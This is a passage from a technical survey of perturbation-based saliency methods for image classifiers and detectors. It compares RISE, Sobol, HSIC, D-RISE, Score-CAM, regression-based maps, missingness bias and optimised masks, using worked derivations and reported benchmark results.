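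| Forward passes | 4,000 or 8,000 | 3,936 | 764 or 1,536 |

HSIC can also measure the interaction between pairs of cells without further passes. It computes the dependence between the score and both cells together, then subtracts the value for each cell alone. With a special choice of K, the remainder is due only to that interaction. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers was 9.2, higher than the 8.2 for the most important single patch, which covered the eye and forehead.

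Novello and colleagues picked these images by hand because many images show no significant interaction. Of the four they present, only the puma image has a pair that ranks above the best single patch. HSIC has no sign, so a high value for a pair again doesn't show whether the classifier needs both parts or whether either one is enough.

### Do the cheaper estimators give the same answer sooner?

Fel and colleagues tested how quickly Sobol attribution and RISE converge, using 7 by 7 grids for both. They ran each method for 10,000 passes on 500 images and compared the maps from shorter runs with that method's 10,000-pass map. After 1,000 passes, the rank correlation was 0.80 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000, it was 0.97 for Sobol and 0.73 for RISE. Novello and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 images, with 13,000 passes for the long run, and found that HSIC converged faster than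 both.

These tests measure repeatability. A method can converge quickly to a map that misses what the classifier uses, and the correlations don't show which method's target was better, because each method had its own. They suggest, however, that 8,000 masks are not always enough for RISE. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, credits RISE's soft masks with "smooth, noise-free saliency maps", but Petsiuk and colleagues themselves report that sampling sometimes makes the maps noisy, especially when objects vary in size.

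In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) credits the quasi-random sequences with halving the computing time. He also reports that attribution maps helped real users identify biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. Producing the same kind of map with fewer passes would not solve that problem.

### Object detectors

An object detector returns many candidate boxes, each with its own class probabilities, so RISE has no single score to use as a weight. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, by Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, introduces D-RISE, which keeps the RISE masks but changes their weights. For each box that the detector proposes for the masked image, D-RISE multiplies the box's overlap with the original box, the similarity of the two boxes' class probabilities, and the detector's confidence that the new box contains any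 object. The product is low if any of the three values is low. The mask's weight is the highest product among these boxes.

Because the target can be any labelled box, D-RISE can examine even an object that the detector missed. It can also highlight evidence outside the box, such as a tap that helps the detector locate a sink. Most of the published maps used 5,000 masks from 16 by 16 grids, which took about 70 seconds per image with the YOLOv3 detector and 170 with Faster R-CNN. The same runs can be used to explain every detection in the image. Maps from 30 by 30 grids were more speckled, because finer grids need more masks for a good estimate.

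*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) finds that plain RISE can be adapted to detectors but explains only the class, not the position of the box. HSIC also works with detectors. In tests by Novello and colleagues on YOLOv4, HSIC took 34 seconds per image with 764 masks, while D-RISE took 155 seconds with 5,000 masks.

### Masks made from the network's own feature maps

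*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces random grids with a convolutional network's own feature maps, which are low-resolution grids that each record where a learned pattern occurs in the photograph. It enlarges each feature map from a chosen layer to the size of the photograph, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the photograph by the result. The increase in the class score over a baseline image determines that map's weight. The final attribution map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero.

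Score-CAM takes one pass per feature map, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG16, and involves no random sampling. It also tests whether the output depends on a feature, which gradients can misrepresent. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the feature map with the largest gradient-based weight covered an animal's head but raised the score less than two others did. However, Score-CAM needs access to the network's internals and can only highlight regions where its feature maps are active. Rescaling also lets a weakly activated feature map mask the image as much as a strongly activated one.

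*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, by Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, presents SISE, which takes feature maps from the end of every convolutional block so that finer early maps supplement the coarse late ones. It uses gradients to discard maps that don't support the class and enlarges the rest bilinearly into masks. It then averages the masks as RISE does, except that it divides each mask by the sum of its values. If two masks both score 0.80, one that keeps 1,000 pixels therefore adds ten times as much to each of them as one that keeps 10,000. This reduces the credit that background pixels get from masks that leave most of the photograph visible. Finally, SISE combines the resulting maps from successive blocks, removing anything in an earlier map that is absent from the next.

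## How much does each design smooth the map?

All of these methods spread a pixel's effect over its neighbours, because they never hide the pixel alone. The amount of spreading is easy to calculate for a model whose score is a sum of pixel effects. The calculation is a worked derivation, not a published result, and real classifiers fit its assumption only in part. With e(v) for the effect of pixel v, and c for the score when the mask hides everything, the model is

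score of the masked image = c + sum over v of e(v) × m(v)

A perfect map would show e(v) at each pixel v. When only one pixel has an effect, a method's map instead shows a shape around that pixel, called the blur kernel. Because the model only adds pixel effects, the map for a whole image is the sum of these kernels, one per pixel, each scaled by that pixel's effect.

### The kernel of a sliding window

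A window of width w slides along one row of pixels, one pixel at a time. Hiding the pixels inside it lowers the score by the sum of their effects. If two pixels are d apart, with d less than w, then w − d of the w windows that cover the first also cover the second. Averaging the score drops over the windows that cover the first pixel therefore gives it a fraction 1 − d/w of the second pixel's effect, and none of that effect once d reaches w.

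The kernel is a triangle that extends w pixels each way and is w pixels wide at half its height. The earlier three-pixel window produced the same shape. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical fractions multiply. With the 64-pixel window that Petsiuk and colleagues compared with RISE, a pixel 32 to the right of the evidence and 32 below it gets ½ × ½ = ¼ of the effect.

Software that writes each drop at the window's centre produces a flat-topped kernel instead of a triangle, but it is also w pixels wide.

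### The kernel of RISE, and its constant offset

For any model, additive or not, the expected value of a RISE map at pixel u is

mean score over all masks + covariance of the score with m(u) / mean mask value

The covariance is positive if scores tend to be higher when pixel u is more visible. The first term adds the same offset to every pixel, so a pixel that doesn't affect the score gets the overall mean score instead of zero. Dividing by the mean mask value, which Sarpong and Commey call a normalisation, rescales the map but doesn't centre it.

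The offset can be much larger than the signal. If the goldfish classifier were additive, with a score of 0 for a blank image and 0.80 for the full photograph, the offset would be 0.40. If the 0.80 were spread evenly over a fish 96 pixels long and 48 high, the map would reach only about 0.48 at the fish's centre, about 0.08 above the offset. The 64-pixel window would give 0.41 there, on a background of zero. The offset doesn't change the ranking of pixels, but it affects metrics that add up attribution, such as the energy share.

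The second term contains the blur. In the additive model, the covariance of the score with m(u) is the sum, over all pixels v, of the effect e(v) times the covariance between m(u) and m(v). Two pixels therefore share credit to the extent that the masks tend to show or hide them together.

Bilinear interpolation turns each grid value into a tent that falls to zero one grid pitch away. Two pixels vary together only if the same tent covers both. The overlap of two tents, averaged over random shifts of the grid, forms a cubic B-spline, a bell-shaped curve that falls to a quarter of its peak at one pitch and to zero at two. This is approximate for RISE because its shifts of up to 32 pixels don't quite cover a full pitch.

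RISE enlarges seven grid values to 256 pixels, so the spacing between values is 256/7, or about 36.6 pixels. A cubic B-spline with this spacing is about 53 pixels wide at half its height, or 1.44 times the spacing.

| Design on a 224-pixel image | Kernel | Width at half height | Reach each way | Visible blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-pixel window, stride 8 | triangle in small steps | about 64 | about 64 | 8 pixels |
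| 32-pixel tiles, no overlap | flat square, fixed to the tile | 32 | to the tile's edge | 32 pixels |
| RISE, 7 by 7 grid | cubic B-spline | about 53 | about 73 | none |

The 64-pixel window blurs the map only slightly more than RISE does, and a 53-pixel window would blur it by almost the same width as RISE. The difference matters mainly when pieces of evidence are near the smallest distance apart that either method can separate. For example, two equal clues 64 pixels apart merge into a level ridge under the 64-pixel window, while a RISE map dips between them to about 70% of its peak, measured above the offset.

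RISE maps look smoother than this comparison suggests because sliding-window maps often have visible blocks. The blocks come from the stride, not the window's size. With a 64-pixel window and a stride of 8, the kernel changes by at most an eighth of its height between neighboring blocks. A map made with 32-pixel tiles has half the blur and so shows more detail, but it looks cruder because it can jump from full credit to none at a tile's edge.

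Sobol attribution maps look smooth because the finished grid of scores is enlarged. The cells stay in place, so the method cannot locate evidence within a cell, and the gradual changes between cells in the enlarged map were not measured. In the additive model, a cell's index is proportional to the square of its total effect, which exaggerates the peaks and can make the map look sharper than the cell size allows.

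Petsiuk and colleagues chose bilinear interpolation partly because they wanted a smooth map. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) explains the choice by the intuition that pixels close to an important pixel are often important too. This is a reasonable assumption for photographs, but the masks build it into every map, including maps of classifiers that rely on a tiny mark.

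The blur also grows with the image if the grid stays at 7 by 7. Danese and colleagues ran RISE this way on images up to 8,192 pixels wide. At that size, the kernel is about 1,930 pixels wide at half height. Their occlusion baseline used windows one-seventh of the image's width, or 1,170 pixels for the largest images.

### Noise that looks like evidence

A sliding window gives the same map every time if the model is deterministic. RISE samples its masks, so its map contains random error, which appears as smooth hills and dips rather than isolated specks.

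A background pixel that has no effect on the score can still get a higher value on the map if, by chance, the masks that kept it visible scored slightly higher than the rest. Those masks also kept most of its neighbours visible, so the neighbours' values rise too. The errors at two pixels are correlated in the same way as their mask values. The correlation is one-half when the pixels are about 26 pixels apart, one-quarter at 37 and zero beyond 73. An accidental hill therefore has the same typical width as the hill around a real clue, and the two can't be told apart by shape.

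A rough standard error needs a few assumptions. Let the 8,000 masks be independent and their scores average 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The B-spline calculation gives mask values a standard deviation of one-third around their mean of one-half. For a pixel with no effect, the error relative to the map's overall level is then

(0.333 / 0.5) × √(0.40² + 0.20²) / √8,000 ≈ 0.0033

The fish's peak of 0.08 is about 25 times this standard error, so 8,000 masks are easily enough to find it. Weak evidence is much harder to detect. A clue that adds 0.03 to the score raises the map by only two-ninths of that, or 0.0067, which is two standard errors. The photograph has room for roughly 40 separate hills, so about one of them should reach that height by chance.

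Much of this error comes from the offset, because RISE multiplies chance differences in how often pixels are visible by the average score. Subtracting the average from every score before weighting the masks removes the offset and, under the same assumptions, reduces the standard error from 0.0033 to 0.0015. Without this subtraction, RISE would need five times as many masks to achieve the same reduction.

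Petsiuk and colleagues ran their full evaluation three times and report a mean deletion score of 0.1076 on ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. They cite small standard deviations in the pointing game as evidence that RISE is robust to the randomness of its masks. But each score is an average over a whole dataset, so it could stay stable even if the peaks in individual maps moved from run to run.

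The noise may also help explain why RISE converged slowly in the test by Fel and colleagues. Most pixels in a photograph are background, and if their true values are nearly equal, their order depends largely on noise. The background ranking can therefore change between a short run and a long one even when the fish looks the same.

A simple way to check a map for noise is to split the masks into two random halves and make a map from each, which needs no extra passes through the model. A peak that appears in only one of the two maps is probably noise. Both maps have the same blur, so their agreement doesn't show that the peaks are sharp.

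### Averaging or solving

If averaging blurs the effects in a known way, it should be possible to recover them from the scores. Each masked image gives one equation, in which c plus the effects of the visible pixels equals the score. Regression finds the effects that best fit all the equations. LIME, an older method, hides superpixels at random and fits a linear model of this kind to them.

RISE gives only 8,000 equations for 50,176 unknown pixel effects, and its smooth masks capture little fine detail. In the averaged map, a pattern of alternating positive and negative effects keeps about 16% of its strength if it repeats every 73 pixels, but about 0.2% if it repeats every 24. Restoring the finer pattern would mean multiplying it, and any noise at that scale, by about 530. Regression therefore needs units larger than a pixel, a penalty that favours simple maps, or both.

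Danese and colleagues use both. They divide an image 224 pixels wide into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and fit one effect per patch, plus an intercept for the constant offset, to the scores from 1,023 random masks. A penalty on the size of the coefficients makes the fit sparse by pushing many of them to exactly zero. The fit also includes Haar wavelets, which are blocky patterns that contrast one part of a square with another at several sizes, so that it can describe broad effects with few coefficients.

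Their results also give a rough idea of how additive real classifiers are. When fitted to only 127 masks, the model explained about 61% of the variance in the scores of unseen masks for ResNet-50 and 63% for VGG16. These figures understate how well the best additive model would do, since 127 masks are too few to determine 256 effects. They were also measured on logits with a fill that keeps coarse colours, while RISE normally uses probabilities and a uniform fill. The kernels above are therefore only a guide to what RISE does on a real network.

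The final map adds a small amount of averaging back in. For each patch, Danese and colleagues take the mean probability over the masks that keep it and subtract the mean over those that hide it. They smooth the result slightly and add it with a weight of 0.15, mainly to rank the many patches with identical regression values. This term is close to a RISE map without the offset. They tested the parts of their method by removing them one at a time on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the scores below are derived from the differences they report.

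| Map | Deletion, ResNet-50 / VGG16 (lower is better) | Insertion, ResNet-50 / VGG16 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.069 / 0.049 | 0.717 / 0.640 |
| Averages only, no regression | 0.117 / 0.097 | 0.725 / 0.672 |
| Regression only, no averages | 0.066 / 0.046 | 0.689 / 0.596 |
| No Haar wavelets in the regression | 0.057 / 0.044 | 0.698 / 0.614 |

Removing the regression worsened deletion by 0.048 on both networks but improved insertion by 0.008 and 0.032. Removing the averages slightly improved deletion but clearly worsened insertion. The sharp part of the map is good for finding the pixels whose removal most lowers the classifier's score, while the blurred part is better for choosing regions from which the classifier can recognise the object.

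Keeping the regression also gave better results on two further tests. Without it, the correlation between the attribution of random patches and the drop in the model's output from hiding them fell by 0.026 on ResNet-50 and 0.032 on VGG16. Scores on ROAD, a variant of deletion that fills removed pixels from their neighbours, worsened by 0.015 and 0.017 respectively. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing regression with averaging, because the regression uses logits and the averages use probabilities.

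Smoothness explains only part of the benefit of using Haar wavelets in the regression. With 127 masks on ResNet-50, the wavelets raised the insertion score from 0.667 to 0.690. When Danese and colleagues shuffled the positions of the patches inside the wavelets, which destroys any spatial smoothness, the score was still 0.683. About two-thirds of the gain remained, as it did on VGG16. Perhaps the extra patterns mainly help the penalised fit keep effects that it would otherwise set to zero.

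### Soft Local Completeness

Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, also solve for the map instead of averaging masks. Completeness usually means that all the attributions in a map add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for a blank one. Haddad and colleagues point out that this is a weak requirement, because one can rescale any map to meet it, even a flat one. They ask for the same agreement on every masked image, so that the attributions of the visible pixels add up to the score of what is visible. No map can usually satisfy all the masks at once, so they minimise

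average over masks of (score above blank − sum of visible attributions)² / (2 × number of visible pixels)

This is a weighted least-squares regression with extra penalties on large values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. The method solves it by gradient descent, which improves the map in small steps. It runs the classifier once per mask and stores the scores, so the steps need no further forward passes and no access to the classifier's internals.

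Haddad and colleagues' gradient formula shows how solving for a map relates to averaging masks. Starting from a map of zeros, a single step would produce a sum of the masks, each weighted by its score and divided by its visible area, much as in SISE. Later steps use only the part of each score that the current map doesn't explain, so the fit can sharpen the blurred first average. In practice, they start from values near 1 and use the Adam optimiser, which adapts the size of each step, so their first step doesn't produce an actual RISE map.

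The 1,000 masks have hard edges, and each grid is shifted by a random amount. Half the masks have patches 32 pixels wide and half have patches 56 pixels wide. Under the additive model, simply averaging these masks would give each patch size the same triangular kernel as a sliding window of that width. A map can therefore be free of blocks without soft-edged masks, provided the patch positions vary enough.

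The method runs more passes than the 1,000 masks require. For each image and patch size, it first tries 13 probabilities of keeping a patch, with 50 masks each, and picks the probability whose scores vary most. This adds 1,300 passes, unless the method reuses some of those masks. A variant with one fixed probability per model avoids the extra passes.

With 1,000 equations for about 50,000 pixels, many maps fit equally well, so the number of steps affects the result. The supplement to *Soft Local Completeness* reports this for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

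| Update steps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.164 | 0.637 |
| 75 | 0.140 | 0.689 |
| 500 | 0.126 | 0.668 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.662 |

After 75 steps, further fitting improves deletion but makes insertion worse. Danese and colleagues found the same trade-off with a different solver, different masks and different networks, so it is less likely to be a quirk of either method. Haddad and colleagues chose 500 steps as a compromise that also gave compact maps people could read.

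The penalty on differences between neighbours directly controls smoothness. Raising its weight from 0 to 1 worsened the deletion score from 0.110 to 0.144 and left the insertion score almost unchanged, at 0.674 and 0.670. On a ResNet, the same penalty slightly improved the overlap with human outlines of the object. Haddad and colleagues say the two penalties make maps more focused and visually clean, which helps the reader more than it improves faithfulness.

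Smaller patches did not reliably produce better maps either. With 1,000 masks, 8-pixel patches scored worse than 32-pixel patches on both deletion (0.135 versus 0.123) and insertion (0.635 versus 0.655). This fits the earlier argument about noise, since the same number of masks has to separate the effects of many more patches.

Because both the masks and the starting map are random, repeated runs on the same image can produce different maps. Taking the median of ten maps at each pixel raised the insertion score from 0.662 to 0.698 and slightly improved the deletion score, from 0.130 to 0.127. A single run with ten times as many masks did better on deletion, at 0.123, but reached only 0.673 on insertion.

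## Do hard mask edges mislead the model?

Interpolation also changes the image the classifier receives. A grey square on the goldfish photograph removes what lay under it but also adds four straight edges, four corners and a flat patch, which photographs in the training set rarely contain. If covering an empty corner of the tank lowers the goldfish probability from 0.80 to 0.74, the drop of 0.06 doesn't show whether the corner helped the classifier a little or the classifier reacted to the square.

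The model's reaction to a grey square probably varies with position, because the square stands out against dark water and almost vanishes against grey gravel. The map may then mark the places where the square is most conspicuous. A reaction of the same size at every position would do little harm, because it would add a constant to the map and not change the ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues chose bilinear enlargement partly because it adds no sharp edges to the masked image.

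### Classifiers that respond to the mask

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how strongly masks can affect a classifier. They use "missingness bias" to mean errors caused by the way a method hides part of an image rather than by the absence of that part. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked out some of the patches and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. A random pattern of black squares resembles a crossword, and the model classified one flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

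Across the whole set of photographs, too, the predictions bunched into a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, when half of each photograph was hidden at random. Blacking out the least salient patches first also flipped predictions quickly, which is hard to explain by lost evidence alone. Once the masks covered a quarter of the image, the network's new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to its original ones.

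This affects attribution maps directly. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. The lists agreed only slightly more than random lists would. To test the explanations, they then hid the top-ranked patches. Hiding patches ranked at random flipped the predictions about as fast as hiding those ranked by LIME.

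These masks disturb a photograph much more than a sliding window does, as a rough count of the edges on a 224-pixel image shows.

| Mask | Share hidden | Expected length of new edges |
|---|---|---|
| One 64-pixel window | 8% | 256 pixels |
| Random half of the 16-pixel patches | 50% | about 2,900 pixels |
| Random half of the 32-pixel tiles | 50% | about 1,340 pixels |
| Random half of the 56-pixel tiles | 50% | about 670 pixels |

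The ResNet-50 results are therefore a concern mainly for methods that hide many hard-edged regions at once. Jain and colleagues found the bias at every patch size from 14 to 56 pixels, with weaker effects for very large patches. Edges could explain this pattern, but larger patches also leave larger pieces of the object intact, so the result doesn't show that edges are the cause.

Replacing the black fill with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel made little difference. Filling with a blurred copy of the image reduced the bias without removing it. Blurring makes the step at a patch's border smaller, but it also leaves some information in the patch. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photograph showed.

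### Outlines that give the object away

A mask that follows an object's outline exactly can also make the region look less important than it is, because the classifier may recognise the object from its silhouette. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) compared black and grey fills with layer masking, which keeps a convolutional network from processing the hidden region. On photographs with the object hidden, the network was least accurate under layer masking, which they took as a sign that it relied least on the mask's shape. For sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive shapes, black and grey fills lowered accuracy much less than layer masking did.

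Superpixels and whole-object segments carry this risk because they are meant to follow outlines. A wider or simpler mask would hide the object's silhouette, but also some of its surroundings.

### What softening costs

Soft edges weaken the measurement because they leave most pixels partly visible. In RISE, seven-eighths of the masks only dim a pixel that lies between grid points, as the derivation showed.

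For a pixel midway between four grid values, the possibilities are as follows.

| Mask value | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of masks | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

Seven-eighths slightly overstates the problem, because some dimmed pixels are almost completely hidden or almost untouched. Averaged over all positions between grid points, a pixel keeps less than a tenth of its contrast with the fill in about 17% of masks and more than nine-tenths in another 17%. In the other 65% or so, the pixel is clearly dimmed but still partly visible.

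A classifier can still use a dimmed pixel. If the fish's eye is 80 brightness levels darker than the skin around it, a mask value of 0.25 leaves a difference of 20 levels, which may be enough to recognise the eye. If it is, the score hardly falls, even though the eye is nominally three-quarters hidden.

The additive model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how many more forward passes soft masks need. Random masks detect a small clue more reliably when the mask value at the clue's pixel varies more. The standard deviation of that value is one-half for a hard mask that hides each pixel half the time and about one-third for RISE's soft masks. If the scores vary equally in both cases, soft masks need (½ ÷ ⅓)² = 2.25 times as many forward passes for the same reliability. They need even more if the classifier still recognises strongly dimmed evidence.

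### Soft edges without a low-resolution grid

A sliding window can also have soft edges, without enlarging a small grid. In its default mode, MONAI slides a window across the image and multiplies the pixels inside by 1 minus a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve whose standard deviation is a quarter of the window's width. This sets the centre pixel to zero and dims the others less towards the border. A faint step remains at the border, where the mask still removes more than a tenth of a pixel's value at the middle of each side.

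The same library offers hard-edged windows filled with a constant, the mean of the patch or the mean of the whole image. Switching between these and the Gaussian mode changes how much the window hides as well as how sharp its edges are. The Gaussian removes only about 35% as much as a hard window of the same width, so it would have to be about 27 pixels wide to hide as much as a 16-pixel hard window. The fill can change too, because the Gaussian mode fades to zero, which may be far from the image's mean.

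Pihlgren and Främling soften the edges of regions of any shape. They set the hidden segments to 0 and everything else to 1, then blur this mask with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 10 pixels. Along a straight border, the mask rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over about 26 pixels. Unlike bilinear enlargement of a regular grid, this method can produce soft-edged superpixels. However, the blur leaves small regions partly visible. When the blurred mask hides a single 32-pixel tile, even the tile's centre keeps about a fifth of its contrast.

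On grid tiles, bilinear and Gaussian masks performed almost equally, with average Symmetric Relevance Gains of 17.6% and 17.8% when the RISE formula was used with a separate score for each pixel. Pihlgren and Främling had chosen the width of the Gaussian to imitate bilinear enlargement, so a large difference would have been surprising. They included no hard-edged masks in the comparison. They also found that per-pixel scores beat per-segment scores, but both came from the same soft-masked images, so the difference reflects how the map was built and not the images the classifier received.

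None of these studies varies edge sharpness alone. RISE uses soft masks and HSIC attribution uses hard ones, but they also differ in sampling and formula. A proper test would keep the same regions, fill and total amount hidden, change only the width of the mask's border, and count how often masks over irrelevant background alter the prediction. Without such a test, the case for soft edges rests on a plausible mechanism and evidence that classifiers respond to hard-edged masks in general.

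### Changing only the fill

The effect of the fill is better documented. Danese and colleagues tested their coarse-to-fine search on VisA, a set of industrial photographs with marked defects, filling the masked areas with either constant grey or the average colour of each block in a 16 by 16 grid. Compared with grey, the block averages raised the energy share by 0.093 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.146), to 0.668, and reduced the average number of forward passes from 143 to 98. The search was shorter on 78 of the 100 images.

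Filling a large square with grey removes its overall colour as well as its detail, so more squares change the score enough to pass the search's threshold and be subdivided. Block averages keep the broad colour and remove only the finer structure, so the search subdivides fewer squares and needs less computation. This suits small defects, but it could hide the importance of a region when the model relies on its broad colour.

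The gain doesn't extend to every method. When Danese and colleagues used the same fill with occlusion, RISE and two other methods, the energy share changed by −0.04 to +0.06, depending on the method and dataset. With their own search, the block averages worsened one version of the deletion score on VisA by 0.042 but did better on another removal test, so the result also depends on the fill used in scoring.

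A smaller experiment by Danese and colleagues tested for false alarms more directly. They hid one 14-pixel patch at a time in 244 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects and recorded how much a ResNet-50's score changed. They then counted the background patches that changed the score more than the median patch on the object did.

| Fill | Background patches with a larger effect than the median object patch |
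|---|---|
| Constant grey | 22.4% |
| Blur | 18.5% |
| Block average | 16.2% |

Some of these background patches may contain real evidence, but that evidence is the same in all three rows, so the differences come from the fill. When Danese and colleagues replaced the whole object, the block average lowered the class score more than a blur that changed the pixels by the same amount on average, so its lower figure here isn't simply a result of hiding less.

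The size, position and geometric sharpness of the patches stayed the same in this test, but some edges were more visible than others. A patch filled with its own average colour usually blends into its surroundings better than a grey one. A good fill can therefore partly replace a soft edge, and comparing fills on hard-edged masks also changes the contrast at the border.

### Correcting the classifier instead of the mask

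Another option is to retrain the classifier on masked images. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 with half the patches missing from each training image. The retrained network kept its predictions much longer as patches were removed, and LIME's explanations of it became distinguishable from random ones. But retraining produces a different network, and a map of what the new network relies on may not describe the original.

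Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network alone and correct its outputs. If z is the list of raw class scores, their method, MCal, replaces it with

corrected scores = W × z + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. They fit both so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the unmasked one. With two classes this takes only six numbers, but with 1,000 classes it takes about a million, and they warn of overfitting.

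They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and unmasked inputs. If p is a class's share of the predictions on masked inputs and q its share on unmasked ones, then

missingness bias = sum over classes of p × ln(p / q)

If a brain-scan classifier predicts "tumour" and "healthy" equally often on complete scans, but predicts "tumour" for 20% of masked scans and "healthy" for 80%, the bias is 0.2 × ln(0.4) + 0.8 × ln(1.6), or about 0.19. It would be zero if masking didn't change these shares.

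By this measure, MCal often did better on medical images, text and tables than changing the fill, retraining or altering the architecture. The correction also improved LIME and SHAP rankings for brain scans. The bias varies with the share of the input that is hidden, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share. A sliding window would then need a different correction from RISE.

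Some of the measured shift may be legitimate. If a mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, but MCal's training target is still "tumour". Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by showing that the shift towards "healthy" persists when the masks avoid the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. Even so, a correction that restores the original answer too readily could hide the effect the attribution map is supposed to measure.

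### Dropping tokens

Vision transformers can hide part of an image without a black square or other fill, so masking adds no artificial edge. They cut the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues hide a patch by deleting its token after this first step. The remaining tokens keep their original positions.

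With tokens dropped, ViT-S still spread its predictions over many classes, and it kept its original answer even when large parts of the image were missing. Its LIME explanations clearly beat random rankings. Retraining it with missing tokens changed little, so the original network could be tested directly. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also gives examples of masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies but vision transformers classify correctly once the masked tokens are dropped.

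Part of the improvement comes from the type of network. Jain and colleagues found that ViT-S showed much less bias than the ResNet-50 even when they blacked out pixels instead of dropping tokens, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. In other kinds of model, built-in support for missing inputs does not always reduce bias. Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost, a decision-tree method, sometimes had more bias when they used its own handling of missing values.

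Token dropping works best when the mask follows the patch grid. A 32-pixel tile from a 7 by 7 grid covers exactly four tokens. A 64-pixel window that moves 8 pixels at a time often cuts through tokens, and Jain and colleagues drop any token that the mask touches, so the window can remove an 80-pixel square, 56% more area than intended. Moving the window 16 pixels at a time avoids this.

The technique also can't use soft masks, because each token is either present or absent, so one would have to round RISE's masks to 0 or 1 for each token. The technique requires access to the network's first step, so it can't be used on a model that accepts only complete images.

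## Why do optimised masks need a limit on detail?

A sliding window or a random mask triggers an odd reaction in the classifier only by chance. Other methods search for the mask that changes the class score most, so a pattern that confuses the classifier without hiding the object can do as well as one that hides it.

Fong and Vedaldi search for a mask by gradient descent. At each step, they calculate how a slight change to each mask value would change the result, then move all the values a little in the direction that improves it. This requires the classifier's gradients, although their paper's title refers to black boxes. Each of the 300 steps takes a forward pass and a backward pass.

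### The objective

With f as the class probability, they minimise

f(masked image) + λ₁ × sum of (1 − m) + λ₂ × sum of |difference between neighbouring mask values|³

averaged over small random shifts between the image and the mask. The response f is low when the mask hides something the classifier needs. The area penalty, weighted by λ₁, charges for everything hidden, since otherwise the mask could cover the whole photograph. The smoothness penalty, weighted by λ₂, is a form of total variation and charges for differences between neighbouring values.

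Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. In the preservation game, the optimiser looks for the smallest visible region that keeps the score high. For the photograph with two goldfish, a deletion mask has to hide both fish, while a preservation mask needs to keep only one. In both games, the search can hide several places at once, which occlusion cannot do.

### How tiny effects add up

A full-resolution mask for the goldfish photograph has 50,176 values, and the optimiser can adjust each one separately. Suppose there are 50,000 background pixels, and hiding any one of them raises the raw goldfish score by 0.0001 for half of the pixels and lowers it by the same amount for the rest. If the effects add, hiding a random half of the background typically changes the score by about 0.01, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Hiding only the 25,000 pixels whose removal lowers the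 score reduces it by 2.5. With the other classes' scores unchanged, the goldfish probability falls from 0.80 to about 0.25, even though the fish is still completely visible.

An adversarial attack works similarly, by combining many small changes that all push the score in the same direction. A mask optimised this way looks like scattered dots. The classifier does respond to that pattern, but the mask doesn't mark the evidence the classifier used in the original photograph.

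Fong and Vedaldi found masks of this kind for GoogLeNet, an image classifier. One added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, which used a constant fill, created sharp marks in the sky instead of removing the pole in the photograph, even though the smoothness penalty had its usual weight. Constant and noise fills produce such artefacts more easily than a blur does because they allow strong colour contrasts.

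### A small grid, a penalty and jitter

Enlarging the mask from a small grid removes most of this freedom, because each value in Fong and Vedaldi's 28 by 28 grid controls a patch of roughly 8 by 8 pixels. They also blur the enlarged mask with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 5 pixels. If the upward and downward pixels in the example above are mixed at random, their effects largely cancel within each patch. Picking the best patches then lowers the raw score by only about 0.25 and the goldfish probability only to 0.76.

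The smoothness penalty discourages isolated patches within that grid. With the published weights of λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.01, and both penalties applied to the grid, hiding one isolated cell adds a penalty of 0.0001 for area and 0.04 for the jumps to its four neighbours. Twenty isolated cells would add 0.8, as much as the goldfish probability. A block about ten cells wide whose edges fade over four steps adds only about 0.035 in total.

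The penalty favours soft edges because it cubes each change in mask value. A single jump of 1 contributes 1 to the sum, while four steps of 0.25 contribute 4 × 0.25³, or about 0.06. With a power of 1 instead of 3, both would contribute 1.

Jitter is the random shift in the objective, here up to 3 pixels. A mask that relies on exact alignment with particular pixels stops working when the image shifts, but a mask over the fish's head still covers most of it.

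Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their masks worked with more than one fill. They blurred the masks further, rounded them to 0 or 1 and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The class scores fell quickly with a constant, noise or blur fill, although they had optimised the masks using only blur. This is good evidence that the masks mark regions that matter, at least at the scale that remains after the extra blurring.

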